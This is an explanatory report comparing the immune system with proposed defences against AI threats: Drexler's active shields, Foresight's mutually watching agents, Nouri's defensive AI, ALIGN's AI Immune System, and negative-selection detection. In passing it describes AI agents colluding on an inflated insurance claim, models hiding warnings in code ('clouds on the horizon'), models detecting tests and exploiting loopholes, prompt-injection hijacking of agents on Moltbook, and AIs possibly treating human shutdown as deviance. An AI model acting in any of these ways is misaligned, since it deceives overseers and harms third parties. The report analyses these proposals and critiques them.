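# Immune systems as a model for defending society against AI threats

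## How the immune system detects, responds and remembers

An animal's immune system is the collection of cells, molecules and tissues that find and destroy invading microbes. Engineers have also used it as a model since the 1980s. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) dates the comparison between computer security and biology to at least 1987, when the term "computer virus" was new, and proposes building computers that defend themselves roughly as bodies do. Later writers have extended the idea to defending whole societies against threats from artificial intelligence (AI).

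They argue that once capable AI is widely available, nobody can prevent every misuse or malfunction at the source, meaning the company that trains or runs the model. Society therefore needs its own defences that detect harm, contain it and learn from it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that supports this position, gives three reasons why prevention at the source can't be complete. First, falling costs bring powerful models within reach of small groups and individuals, who are too numerous to supervise across every jurisdiction. Second, safeguards fail. Users talk models out of their refusals, thieves could steal a model, and anyone who has a copy of an openly published model can cheaply remove its safeguards. Third, the same capability often serves both attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps people fix them as well as exploit them,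 so restricting it at the source also hinders defenders.

The essay concludes that societies should also act downstream of the model, by discouraging harmful use, blocking the first harm and repairing what follows. Against fraudulent emails that AI tailors to each victim, this could mean visible enforcement of the law, better spam filters, public warnings, and compensation for people who still lose money. The essay compares this approach to road safety and adaptation to climate change, and its argument doesn't depend on biology. The immune system might add a detailed working example of many detectors, several speeds of response and a memory, with a long record of how such a system can go wrong.

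This report considers four AI threats. People can use AI to carry out cyberattacks, to help them make biological weapons, or to manipulate the public on a mass scale through fraud and disinformation. The fourth threat is an AI agent that misbehaves. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, often without a human approving each step. This threat is the least like an infection, because the agent starts out inside the defenses, with access that its owner gave it.

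### Barriers and the first hours

The skin keeps bacteria out of a person's foot until a splinter carries them in. Skin and the body's other outer surfaces, including the mucus-covered linings of the gut and airways, are its first defence, and many of them also produce proteins that work as natural antibiotics. A barrier can block microbes without telling one from another. According to W. W. Norton's *Principles of innate immunity*, enormous numbers of bacteria live in the gut and normally do no harm while mucus confines them there. These bacteria are foreign to the body, but a microbe is a pathogen only if it does damage that causes disease.

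Once the splinter has broken the barrier, innate immunity responds within minutes. This general part of the immune response reacts to fixed signs of infection or injury. Macrophages, large cells that live in almost every tissue and engulf microbes, carry receptors for molecules that many microbes share and the body's own cells lack, such as certain components of bacterial cell walls. A person inherits fewer than a hundred types of these receptors and keeps them unchanged for life. Such a small set can work because the molecules it matches have barely changed during evolution. Other receptors respond to damage. ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, is not normally found outside them, so its presence there suggests that cells have burst.

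A macrophage whose receptors bind such a sign is a detector, meaning anything that raises an alarm when it meets a pattern it matches, whether an immune cell, a program or an institution. The macrophage raises the alarm by releasing cytokines, signalling proteins that change the behaviour of nearby cells. They make blood vessels around the wound wider, leakier and stickier. Fluid seeps into the tissue, and white blood cells called neutrophils crawl out through the vessel walls and engulf bacteria. Meanwhile, a group of about 30 blood proteins called complement coats the bacteria, making them easier to engulf. The resulting inflammation makes the foot hot, red, swollen and painful.

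The response is much the same whichever common bacterium the splinter carried. It is crude and uncomfortable, but innate defences like this one stop most infections, according to W. W. Norton's *Elements of the Immune System and Their Roles in Defense*.

### A specific response takes about a week

Some bacteria survive this treatment. The body fights them with adaptive immunity, the slower part of the immune response, which produces cells specific to one invader and keeps some of them as memory cells. These cells are lymphocytes, white blood cells of two main types, B cells and T cells. Each lymphocyte carries receptors of a single kind that bind a particular molecular shape. An antigen is any molecule that such a receptor can bind.

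Forrest and colleagues cite an estimate that the immune system must be able to detect as many as 10<sup>16</sup> patterns, with only about 10<sup>5</sup> genes to build the whole body (biologists have since cut the human gene count to around 20,000). The body therefore cannot have a separate gene for each receptor. Instead, developing lymphocytes randomly join gene segments from a set of a few hundred, with further random changes at the joints. According to W. W. Norton's *Principles of adaptive immunity*, a person has lymphocytes of at least 100 million different specificities at any one time. The body makes nearly all of them before a matching invader arrives, and most will never meet one. Random production also yields receptors that match the body's own tissues, and the body destroys many of those cells before they mature. Engineers later copied this step and kept its biological name,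 negative selection.

In the infected foot, the handover from innate to adaptive immunity begins when a dendritic cell, a type of innate cell, engulfs bacteria at the wound and cuts them up. It then travels through the lymphatic vessels to a lymph node behind the knee, where it displays fragments of bacterial protein on its surface. T cells pass continually through the node. They can bind only fragments that another cell displays this way, not whole bacteria, and very few T cells match any given fragment. A mouse may have a few hundred lymphocytes that match a given antigen.

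A match starts the response only if the dendritic cell also carries a second set of surface molecules, which it makes after its innate receptors have bound signs of a microbe. The specific system therefore depends on the less precise innate system for evidence that a microbe is present. Immunologists saw the effects of this requirement long before they could explain it. In experimental immunisations, purified proteins often provoked no response unless the experimenter mixed in killed bacteria or bacterial extracts, a trick that the immunologist Charles Janeway called the field's "dirty little secret".

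Once both conditions are met, the T cell stops moving, swells, and starts to divide two to four times a day. After three to five days, ten doublings have produced about a thousand descendants, all with the same receptor. The immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed this process, called clonal selection, in the 1950s. The body already has a vast variety of these cells, and the few that match an antigen multiply. Their receptors don't change to fit the invader at this stage.

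Some T cells kill infected cells, which matters most against viruses, and others help macrophages and B cells act. Activated B cells become plasma cells, which release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. Antibodies bind to the invader and block it or mark it for destruction. After a T or B cell recognizes an invader, its descendants take four to six days to start working, so a first adaptive response becomes effective about a week after infection. Until then, the body relies on innate immunity.

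B cells, unlike T cells, go on to improve their receptors through a few weeks of natural selection inside the lymph node. They mutate their receptor genes as they divide, and the variants compete for antigen and for help from T cells. *From Antibody Repertoires to Cell-Cell Interactions to Molecular Networks* describes how the better binders multiply and mutate again while the others die. Several rounds can raise binding strength as much as 10,000-fold, according to *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory*.

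### Memory and the second encounter

After the bacteria are gone, most of the lymphocytes that multiplied to fight them die. The survivors make up immune memory and are of two broad kinds. Memory cells stay inactive but multiply quickly if the same antigen returns. Long-lived plasma cells, most of them in the bone marrow, keep releasing antibodies even without the antigen.

*Multiple Levels of Immunological Memory and Their Association with Vaccination* (Bugya, Prechl and colleagues, 2021) compares the body's first and second encounters with the same invader. In the first, the body needs about a week to clear the infection and several weeks to finish building its memory. In the second, antibodies already in the blood act at once and may stop the invader before it causes an infection. Memory T cells reach the site within a day, and other memory cells begin multiplying within a few days.

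Immune memory speeds up the response only to antigens the body has already met. An animal that has met antigen A and later receives A together with a new antigen B responds quickly to A, but responds to B as slowly as in any first encounter. Bugya and colleagues describe two exceptions. Some memory B cells bind only loosely, so they may still recognise a pathogen that has changed. Innate cells can also stay generally more ready to respond for up to a year after an exposure. This "trained immunity" may be why the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis has reduced illness and death among infants by more than protection against tuberculosis alone would explain.

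Vaccination produces immune memory without the disease. People used immune memory long before they understood it. Reinke, Schorr and Lee (2026), in *Why are long-lived plasma cells long-lived?*, cite Thucydides, who noted that survivors of the plague of Athens in 430 BCE rarely caught it again. By about 1000 CE, people in parts of Asia and Africa were deliberately exposing healthy people to material from smallpox sores, and in 1796 Edward Jenner substituted the milder cowpox. A modern vaccine contains a weakened or killed microbe, part of one, or genetic instructions for making a part. The response to a first dose follows a timetable similar to that of an infection, and a booster dose then works as a second encounter. Montgomery and Larbi (2025), in *Monitoring Immune Responses to Vaccination*, put the innate reaction to a first dose at minutes to hours, the first wave of specific cells at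 seven to ten days and the peak of antibodies at two to four weeks. Vaccination therefore has to happen weeks before the exposure it is meant to protect against.

Antibody levels fall at very different rates. *Identification of a Consolidation Phase in Immunological Memory* cites estimates of how long they take to halve: 11 years for tetanus, 19 for diphtheria, 50 for the chickenpox virus and more than 200 for measles and mumps. Reinke and colleagues cite 3,014 years for measles. Both measles figures far exceed a human lifetime, so they are best read as meaning that the decline is too slow to measure within one. According to *Immune Response to MVA-BN Vaccination for Mpox*, a model of a newer vaccine against smallpox and mpox predicted that average antibody levels would become undetectable after about 15.5 months. Reinke and colleagues add that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 have failed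 to produce lasting antibody from long-lived plasma cells. These cells survive only in certain niches, whose number appears to be fixed, and new cells compete with old ones for a place.

Smallpox is the great success of vaccination, but it was an unusually easy target, with three advantages that few other pathogens combine. The virus changes slowly, so immunity acquired in infancy stays effective. The vaccine causes a real but mild infection in the skin, which closely mimics the disease. Smallpox also infects only humans (W. W. Norton), so once vaccination had broken the chain of transmission, the virus had no animal population in which to survive.

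### Harm from the defence itself

An immune system that makes random detectors and arms them needs mechanisms to stop it from attacking the body or harmless outsiders such as food and gut bacteria. Together, these mechanisms are called tolerance. (Plant scientists use the same word for a tissue's ability to withstand damage.) One mechanism is to destroy dangerous lymphocytes early. Another is regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering these cells (Karolinska Institutet, *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, 2025).

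Autoimmunity is an immune attack on the body's own healthy parts. By analogy, the term can describe any defence that attacks what it protects. Autoimmune diseases are not rare. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* estimates that about 15.4 million people, or 4.6% of the population, have one, while *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* finds a prevalence of 8.6% among people with statutory health insurance in Germany. The two studies count different diseases in different kinds of records, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence that the countries' true rates differ.

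The immune system overreacts when it responds to a real threat so forcefully that the response does more harm than the threat would have done. In avian influenza, for example, a runaway release of cytokines contributes to the high death rate.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Any detector can miss harmful cases and flag harmless ones. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. How useful an alarm is depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases that are harmful. For example, if an email filter examines 100,000 messages and 100 are fraudulent, the base rate is 0.1%.

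| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The filter misses 10 of the 100 fraudulent messages, a miss rate of 10%, and flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, a false alarm rate of 1%. Even with these respectable error rates, only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are real, about one in twelve, because the base rate of fraud is 0.1%. If one message in ten were fraudulent, ten in eleven of the same filter's alarms would be real. Anyone searching millions of AI users for the few who intend to build a weapon faces a similarly low base rate, or a far lower one.

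Forrest and colleagues, designing defenses for computers, said they preferred misses to false alarms because a later layer may catch what an earlier one let through. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1%. If each also flags 1% of harmless cases, and either alarm triggers a response, the combined false alarm rate is nearly 2%. Adding layers therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms, which supports their preference. But these figures assume that the layers fail independently, and an attacker who has studied both may get past them with the same trick.

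### From the body to society

Forrest and colleagues wanted computer security to borrow general properties from immunity: several layers of protection, detection without central control, different detectors at different sites, and sensitivity to attacks that nobody has seen before. They cautioned that immune systems have nothing to do with keeping secrets or protecting privacy, and that the analogy works only if its users keep what is essential about how immunity processes information and drop the rest. Choosing what to keep is harder for a society, which is less like a body than a computer network is, so each social counterpart in the table is a claim that still needs testing.

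| Immune function | In the body | Proposed social counterpart (to be tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Skin and mucus keep most microbes out | Model safeguards, access controls and well-maintained software keep most attacks out |
| Innate recognition | Fixed receptors bind common signs of microbes or damage | Standing monitors flag common signs of attack or harm |
| Inflammation | A fast, local, costly reaction brings in more cells | Operators isolate a network or suspend an account or AI agent while they investigate |
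| Presentation | Dendritic cells carry fragments to the lymph nodes | Victims send samples and incident reports to specialists |
| Clonal selection and refinement | The few matching cells multiply, and their antibodies improve | Money and staff move to the countermeasures that work, and testing improves them |
| Memory | Specific cells and antibodies persist | Defenders share signatures, stored patterns by which they recognise known attacks |
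| Vaccination | A safe exposure comes before the dangerous one | Organisations rehearse attacks, and people practise on weakened examples of manipulation |
| Tolerance | Deletion and restraint protect healthy tissue | Thresholds, human review and appeals protect legitimate users |

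## Proposals for a society-wide immune system

Proposals to give a whole society an immune system are about as old as proposals to give one to computers. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, proposed defending the Earth with machines that would act "somewhat like the white blood cells of the human immune system". Later writers have extended the idea to biological weapons, disinformation and AI agents. They disagree about who should control such a defence and how much it should do before a person approves.

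### Active shields against self-replicating machines

Drexler worried about nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom. He expected engineers to build assemblers, microscopic machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. If a dangerous self-copying machine escaped, or someone released it on purpose, it could spread like a germ.

Drexler argued that an attacker would have a head start because a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He therefore thought that whoever built the first assemblers should buy time. They could distribute only limited versions that made approved products, and let people experiment inside sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone broke in. He expected these measures only to delay the danger, since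 other groups would eventually develop assemblers on their own. Stopping those groups indefinitely would require universal policing "on a totalitarian scale", which he thought roughly as dangerous as the replicators.

The time gained would go into developing active shields, automated defences that fight dangerous replicators wherever they appear. Drexler could not say how a shield would recognise a replicator, and he admitted that nobody could yet describe replicators or shields accurately. He proposed that engineers, hobbyists and automated design programs compete inside the sealed laboratories, some building threats and others building shields, until a design reliably won. They would then test the best designs in Earth-like environments in space.

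Drexler argued from analogy because there were no replicators to test defences against. Cells fight off viruses, bodies fight off bacteria, and societies use police against criminals. In each case the two sides are similar kinds of system, so the attacker has no obvious edge, while the defender fights on prepared ground with more resources within reach. These examples are decent evidence that defence against replicators can work, but a shield for the only inhabited planet would have to work every time. They are poor evidence for that, and Drexler concedes that failures in nature have been common.

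His second argument is political. If the group that leads in nanotechnology uses its strength to stop rivals from catching up, the shield will face only attacks prepared in secret. AI engineers working a million times faster than people could also give the shield's designers the equivalent of a million-year lead. The shield's prospects then depend a good deal on one power being dominant and behaving well.

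Once a shield was running, nobody would authorise its individual actions. Drexler illustrates this with a missile defence in space. Its sensors would look for a mass launch, and it would fire if its computers classified the launch as a first strike. It would not respond to anything smaller, so its owners could not use it to attack or blockade anyone, and no general would command it day to day. People would control the system by deciding in advance what it could do, and other countries could inspect its key components to check. Control would therefore depend entirely on the design, and a bad rule built into the system would be much harder to correct than a general's bad order, which can be withdrawn.

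### Watchers that watch one another

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, keeps the idea of an active shield but without a dominant power. They wrote it for the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with emerging technology, and its latest references date from 2017. All parties would release the shield simultaneously, using a design anyone could inspect, so that nobody would have to put much trust in any single institution.

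To prevent an attack with biological or nanotechnological weapons, somebody would have to watch small laboratories that use general-purpose equipment. Peterson and colleagues accept that this takes about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They consider three ways to do it. A government could watch everyone, which invites abuse. Citizens could watch the government in return, which curbs abuse but destroys privacy. They prefer a network of automatic agents that keep their data confidential, even from their operators, until something sets off a tripwire that everyone agreed on beforehand.

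Peterson and colleagues cite the precedent of ThinThread, a programme that William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could read the data only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. According to Peterson and colleagues, the programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without these protections eventually replaced it. The example suggests that a technical tripwire is feasible, but it also shows that a tripwire offers little protection if the agency running it can remove it.

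Besides reporting, the shield's watchers would monitor one another and take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. Together they would hold what Peterson and colleagues call an effective monopoly of force. This is in some tension with calling the shield "decentralised", because although no one at the centre would give orders, everyone would live under a single set of rules and nobody could opt out.

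Peterson and colleagues also don't know how to make the transition to a shield. Engineers could simulate one long before anyone could build it, which leaves time to negotiate a joint release. But the first side able to deploy a shield could attack instead, and the fear that a rival will do so gives even peaceful parties a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer" to this problem.

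The scheme also requires computers that nobody can subvert, since anyone who took over the watchers would gain control of their force. Programmers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure alternative is unlikely to spread. Peterson and colleagues place some hope in Ethereum, a blockchain whose programs execute automatically and are constantly attacked. Its first significant commercial program, an investment fund called The DAO, contained a known bug, which hackers used to take about $60 million. Ethereum's community then changed the software to undo the theft. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because people had overridden rules that nobody was supposed to be able to override. For a system with a monopoly of force, it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the automatic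 rule was wrong and that it was useful for people to be able to reverse it.

They take the same approach to advanced AI. Drexler had already suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems. Peterson and colleagues would have many parties deploy many AIs with different goals, so that none could dominate, rather than try to give one supreme AI the right goals. Their model is the US Constitution, which sets institutions against each other to prevent tyranny, even though this slows decisions. They note that the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years.

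That record is encouraging, but it comes from people, who can't copy themselves and find it hard to conspire without leaving traces. AIs may not share these limits. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a later book on the same themes, describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI gave investment advice while holding bad inside news about Microsoft. It was told not to disclose the news but could discuss the weather. Asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers found the remark cryptic, but a second AI decoded the warning and changed its investment decision. AIs meant to keep each other in check could cooperate through such messages without anyone noticing. Another chapter, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, uses Drexler's term in the phrase "multipolar active shields".

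### Nouri's digital immune system

In *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ali Nouri (2025) proposes something much closer to existing products. He argues that US policy relies on two methods, neither of which fully works. Export controls deny rivals the best chips, but the Chinese company Huawei makes up for weaker chips by networking hundreds of them. Developers build safeguards into their models, but in safety tests Anthropic's Opus 4 still produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses and broke into several computers without help. Openly published models have no enforceable safeguards.

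He therefore wants a third method, "defensive AI", meaning specialised models that learn both normal activity and known attack patterns, and respond to trouble before a human notices it. In a power grid, such a model would flag abnormal voltages, or code running silently at a substation. At a company that makes DNA to order, it would compare each order with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found a toxin gene or an unusual combination. On social media, it would flag faked images and coordinated bots before they spread.

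As evidence, Nouri points out that banks already flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and that email providers use similar models to catch phishing messages that simpler filters miss. But banks are unusually well placed to do this, because they see fraud constantly and their customers complain about charges they didn't make, which gives the models a steady supply of corrections. Hardly anyone orders DNA for a weapon, so a model that screens orders has few real cases to learn from, and nearly all of its alarms will be false. Nouri himself says that current disinformation detectors are not keeping up.

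His argument is better supported for software, where he cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Three days after his article appeared, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) named a system by Team Atlanta as the winner. Over two years, competing teams had built AI systems that found and patched flaws in open-source software by themselves, and these systems are open source too. The result is substantial, but patching a flaw is more like mending the skin than catching a microbe that has got through it.

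Nouri asks Washington to take five steps:

- fund purpose-built defensive models through DARPA, the national laboratories and an expanded AI safety institute;
- form a coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and industry groups to test the tools and vouch for them;
- help small utilities, schools and local governments deploy them;
- involve the scientists, engineers and operators who know the systems at risk;
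- protect the defensive models themselves, which will handle sensitive data deep inside critical infrastructure and so make attractive targets.

None of these steps specifies when a model may act on its own, or how a researcher can get a DNA order released if the model wrongly blocks it. Nouri expects defensive AI to act autonomously, so he can't leave those questions to the operator on duty.

### ALIGN's case against human oversight

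The most elaborate proposal, the AI Immune System, comes from Japan. AI systems would continuously monitor one another and neutralise dangerous agents, and the system would also cover catastrophic acts that people carry out through AI. It is the central project of the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) set up on 1 January 2026. The chapter pursues the aim of the "Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto", published in June 2025, in which Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo called for humans and AIs to flourish together and protect each other.

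The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* argues that human oversight is failing in two ways. The first, "pursuit failure", is that people are too slow. ALIGN says an error can spread through 50 or more connected systems in tens of seconds, while humans notice it after ten minutes and can act only after thirty. Its main real-world example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Tens of thousands of agents joined within a week. Attackers planted text that hijacked agents' instructions, manipulated reputations and exploited holes in the site's database, all faster than the operators could follow.

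The second, "imposed failure", is that standards set by humans no longer work. ALIGN counts 15 cases between August 2024 and February 2026 in which AI systems outgrew a test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, the best scores rose from single digits to about 50% in under a year. ALIGN adds that models often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes. It also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people can't, even in principle, explain, predict or control a sufficiently complex AI.

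The argument from speed is stronger than the argument about standards. ALIGN gives no source for its figures on spreading errors, and one new website is a small sample, but software clearly acts faster than people. The argument about standards confuses measuring a model's ability with judging its conduct. Most of the tests on ALIGN's list measure knowledge and reasoning. When a model masters them, people lose a way to measure its ability, but they can still say that fraud is wrong. Evasion is a more serious problem, but a model that can hide its conduct from human-written tests might also hide it from AI-written ones.

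ALIGN argues that Yampolskiy assumes a human monitor, and that an AI monitor escapes many of the limits he describes. But Yampolskiy has also argued that AI monitors can't be accurate, because nobody can predict what abilities a system will acquire. ALIGN replies that its monitors would look for statistical anomalies in what agents do rather than depend on prediction, much as immune cells respond to molecular patterns without understanding the virus. This could work well against harm that builds up in steps, but it offers little protection against an agent that behaves normally until it does something irreversible.

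### How the AI Immune System would work

ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* sets out four layers. Suppose a company's purchasing agent starts sending its passwords to other companies' agents.

1. Edge Sensors, lightweight detectors that follow each agent's behaviour and use of resources, notice the change.
2. Local Guardians combine the sensors' signals and act at once, for instance by isolating the agent's process or cutting its computing power.
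3. If the threat calls for a wider judgement, a Regional Hub makes a collective decision. Thousands of monitoring nodes use a voting protocol that should reach agreement in one to three seconds, even when some nodes are compromised.
4. The Global Nervous Net combines threat patterns from around the world and updates the policies that the lower layers follow.

The whole sequence should take 15 to 30 seconds. ALIGN also names five technologies that would support the voting protocol. Agents would report each other's anomalies through a shared surveillance protocol. A second tool would verify the history of changes to each agent's code, and a third would convert behaviour into strings of numbers and flag agents that drift from their baseline. A fourth would turn international agreements into programs that automatically flag violations. The fifth would manage escalation, moving from dialogue through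 restriction and isolation to human judgement as the threat grows more severe.

The response time of 15 to 30 seconds is a design target, and ALIGN reports no measurements to support it. The comparison with biology supports it only partly. As ALIGN points out, the body copes with pathogens it has never met, but for about the first week it has only the crude innate response. A half-minute response to an unfamiliar AI agent would presumably have to be just as crude. Escalation ends with human judgement in the most serious cases, which takes many minutes by ALIGN's figures, so isolation would have to contain a dangerous agent until then.

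ALIGN proposes reducing the human role in stages. In 2026 and 2027, the system would detect threats and recommend responses, while people made the decisions. From 2027 to 2032, it would handle known threats by itself, and people would stay involved in novel cases. Between 2032 and 2035, it would become almost fully autonomous and monitor for "ethical deviation" as well as catastrophic acts by AIs and humans. This order is sensible because automatic judgement is least trustworthy in novel cases. But it means that until about 2032, the promised speed would apply only to known threats.

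### Letting AIs set the standards

A monitor needs a standard for telling deviant behaviour from acceptable behaviour. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, from the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, covers a July 2025 panel in Tokyo that discussed this problem. Kazuya Saginawa, who runs bitgrit, a data-science company that works with the project, asked how anyone could judge deviation in a society of AIs with diverse beliefs. Yamakawa answered that evidence should gradually settle disputes about facts, while disputes about values call for higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. The panel also discussed having AI rather than people construct the safety rules.

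ALIGN has since made this a central part of its plan, under the name Emergent Machine Ethics. Standards would arise from interactions among AIs and other intelligences, and the monitors would enforce those standards. ALIGN expects the standards to be stable for two reasons. First, whatever its other goals, an AI has an interest in a stable society and in its own survival, so it has less reason to evade rules that protect both. Second, digital beings can copy information with almost no resources and share knowledge without using it up, so cooperation should benefit them more than it has benefited living things.

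Even if all of this is right, it shows only that AIs might agree on rules and keep them. The rules could still be bad for people. In ALIGN's own example of misconduct, two AI agents assessing an insurance claim agree to inflate it by 20% and split the difference. Both agents gain from cooperating, and their arrangement could be stable. It is misconduct because it harms somebody outside it, and a standard that emerged among the agents need not give that person any weight. An interest in self-preservation could also lead AIs to treat a human's attempt to shut one down as deviant.

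The project's proponents acknowledge part of this. They note that a body's immune system clearly serves its host, but that it is unclear whom an AI society's immune system would serve, who or what would set its criteria, and whether those criteria would stay in line with wider welfare. ALIGN plans "human co-creation groundwork" to bring in human values early on, and later to prepare people to adapt to influence from the AI society. It says this can raise the odds of acceptable standards but can't guarantee them. That is a major admission for a system that is also meant to police humans. Using AI monitors for their speed doesn't require giving up control of the standards, because people can still write the rules the monitors apply.

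*Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls AI monitoring of AI agents promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors are subject to the same risks as the agents they watch. If people rely on agents because they expect monitors to be watching, a failure could do broad and lasting damage. ALIGN argues that fooling every monitor at once becomes exponentially harder as the network grows, but this holds only if the monitors don't share the same weaknesses.

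### The Detection Challenge

ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System* (2026) announced the first practical test, a small Detection Challenge open from 1 April to 31 May 2026 with prizes totaling $3,000. The original plan used insurance assessments and moved from open collusion to code words, with an optional stage on cartels. According to bitgrit, entrants in the actual contest trained models to label conversations between AI agents as harmful or harmless. They could use openly available models but not commercial ones such as GPT or Claude, and their code had to run on a single modest graphics processor.

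Humans defined harm for this contest, and coordination that benefited everyone, including people, counted as harmless. The organisers expected to name the winners on 30 June, but neither ALIGN nor bitgrit appears to have published results. Even an excellent score would support only the outermost layer, the Edge Sensors, because the contest didn't involve agents monitoring each other, isolating an agent or reaching a decision in 30 seconds. Accuracy on a prepared set of conversations also can't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in ordinary traffic, where harmful exchanges are probably much rarer.

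ALIGN is trying to build infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this kind of infrastructure as less mature than other infrastructure for agents.

### Who controls the response

The four proposals differ in who runs the detectors, who makes the rules and who approves a response.

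| Proposal | Who runs the detectors | Who makes the rules | Who approves a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | The leading power, perhaps jointly with others | The shield's builders | Nobody case by case; the design fixes the response |
| Peterson and colleagues | Many parties, whose watchers check one another | All parties, before a joint release | Nobody case by case; humans see private data only after a tripwire |
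| Nouri | Each bank, utility, laboratory or platform | Not specified; a national coalition sets standards for the tools | Usually the model; he describes no approval step |
| ALIGN | AI agents, local guardians and regional hubs | Humans at first, later AIs and humans together | Humans until 2027, then mostly the system |

These designs all spread detection over many places, but they differ in how widely they spread power. Drexler's shield could have countless parts and still follow rules that a single alliance wrote. Nouri's design spreads power most widely, because a bank and a power company could each run their own defence, and a mistake at one need not affect the other. ALIGN's Global Nervous Net can change policy for every layer at once, so it would spread a bad countermeasure as quickly as a good one.

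None of the four proposals has a person approve each response once the system is mature, because an attack may be over before anyone reads the alert. People must instead exercise authority beforehand, by setting rules for what the system may do, or afterwards, by reviewing and reversing its actions. The proposals cover the rules in much more detail than reversal. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), a design for vaccinating AI agents against attacks, raises the same problem at a smaller scale, since it is unclear who is responsible when a protected agent wrongly blocks a harmless action.

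### Borrowing the mechanism or only the word

Some of these designs use immunology, while others mostly borrow its vocabulary. One way to tell is to remove the comparison and see whether the design changes. The work of Forrest and colleagues would change a lot, and so would the algorithm that engineers based on the body's removal of self-matching cells.

Nouri's proposal would lose only a phrase without the immune analogy. Banks could have built fraud detectors without knowing about white blood cells, and his policy steps would be the same if he compared defensive AI to a burglar alarm. Peterson and colleagues hardly mention immunity, since their paper relies on constitutions and secure software. Drexler uses the immune system mainly as proof that molecular machines can defend against other molecular machines. He also takes from it the idea of a mobile defence that draws on the resources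 of the whole territory, but he does not take a method of recognition, the part of immunity his shield would most need.

ALIGN borrows more from the immune system than the other proposals do. Its quick local containment resembles inflammation, its slower, wider layers loosely follow the shift to adaptive immunity, and its global store of threat patterns would serve as a memory. But immune cells don't take formal votes on a diagnosis, and ALIGN's voting protocol comes from distributed computing. ALIGN also compares its emergent standards to the way the body learns to tell self from nonself. The body does this partly by removing immune cells that react to its own tissue. ALIGN doesn't yet describe an equivalent way to remove monitors that attack harmless agents.

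## Detecting what is foreign by negative selection

A defence that recognises only known attacks will miss new ones. Negative selection addresses this by starting from a record of self, meaning whatever belongs to the protected body or system, and treating everything else, called nonself, as suspect. The body screens its T cells this way, and in 1994 three computer scientists and an immunologist based an algorithm on the process. Few attempts to borrow from immunity have copied a mechanism so closely, and later researchers tested this one thoroughly enough to find where it fails.

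### Screening T cells in the thymus

Young T cells have random receptors. They mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where other cells show them fragments of the body's own proteins. A T cell that binds one of the fragments strongly dies. The thymus also removes T cells whose receptors can't bind the molecules that display the fragments, since these cells would never recognise anything. The survivors bind the fragments only weakly. Only 2% to 5% of young T cells leave the thymus alive, according to *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, 2006).

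This screening requires good information about the body but none about microbes, so the surviving cells can recognise a microbe that the body has never met. A barrier keeps foreign material out of the thymus, so young T cells meet almost nothing there except the body's own molecules. If microbes got in during the screening, the thymus would delete the cells that could fight them.

### The algorithm of 1994

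*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a way to detect changes to computer files, such as those a virus makes. Most virus detectors of the time scanned for signatures of known viruses and so missed new ones. This method cuts a file into strings of equal length, called self strings. It generates random strings of the same length, discards any that match a self string, and keeps the rest as detectors. It then regularly compares the file with the detectors. Because no detector matched the original file, a match means the file has changed.

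Their example is a file of 32 bits, cut into eight strings:

0010 1000 1001 0000 0100 0010 1001 0011

Suppose the program generates 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. It discards 1000 and 1001, which both occur in the file, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus then changes the last string from 0011 to 0111, the new string matches a detector and the program reports a change. If the virus changes it to 0110 instead, the program misses the change, because the two detectors cover only two of the ten four-bit strings foreign to this file. No number of detectors would catch a change that adds no foreign string, such as deleting a string or overwriting 0011 with a copy of 0000.

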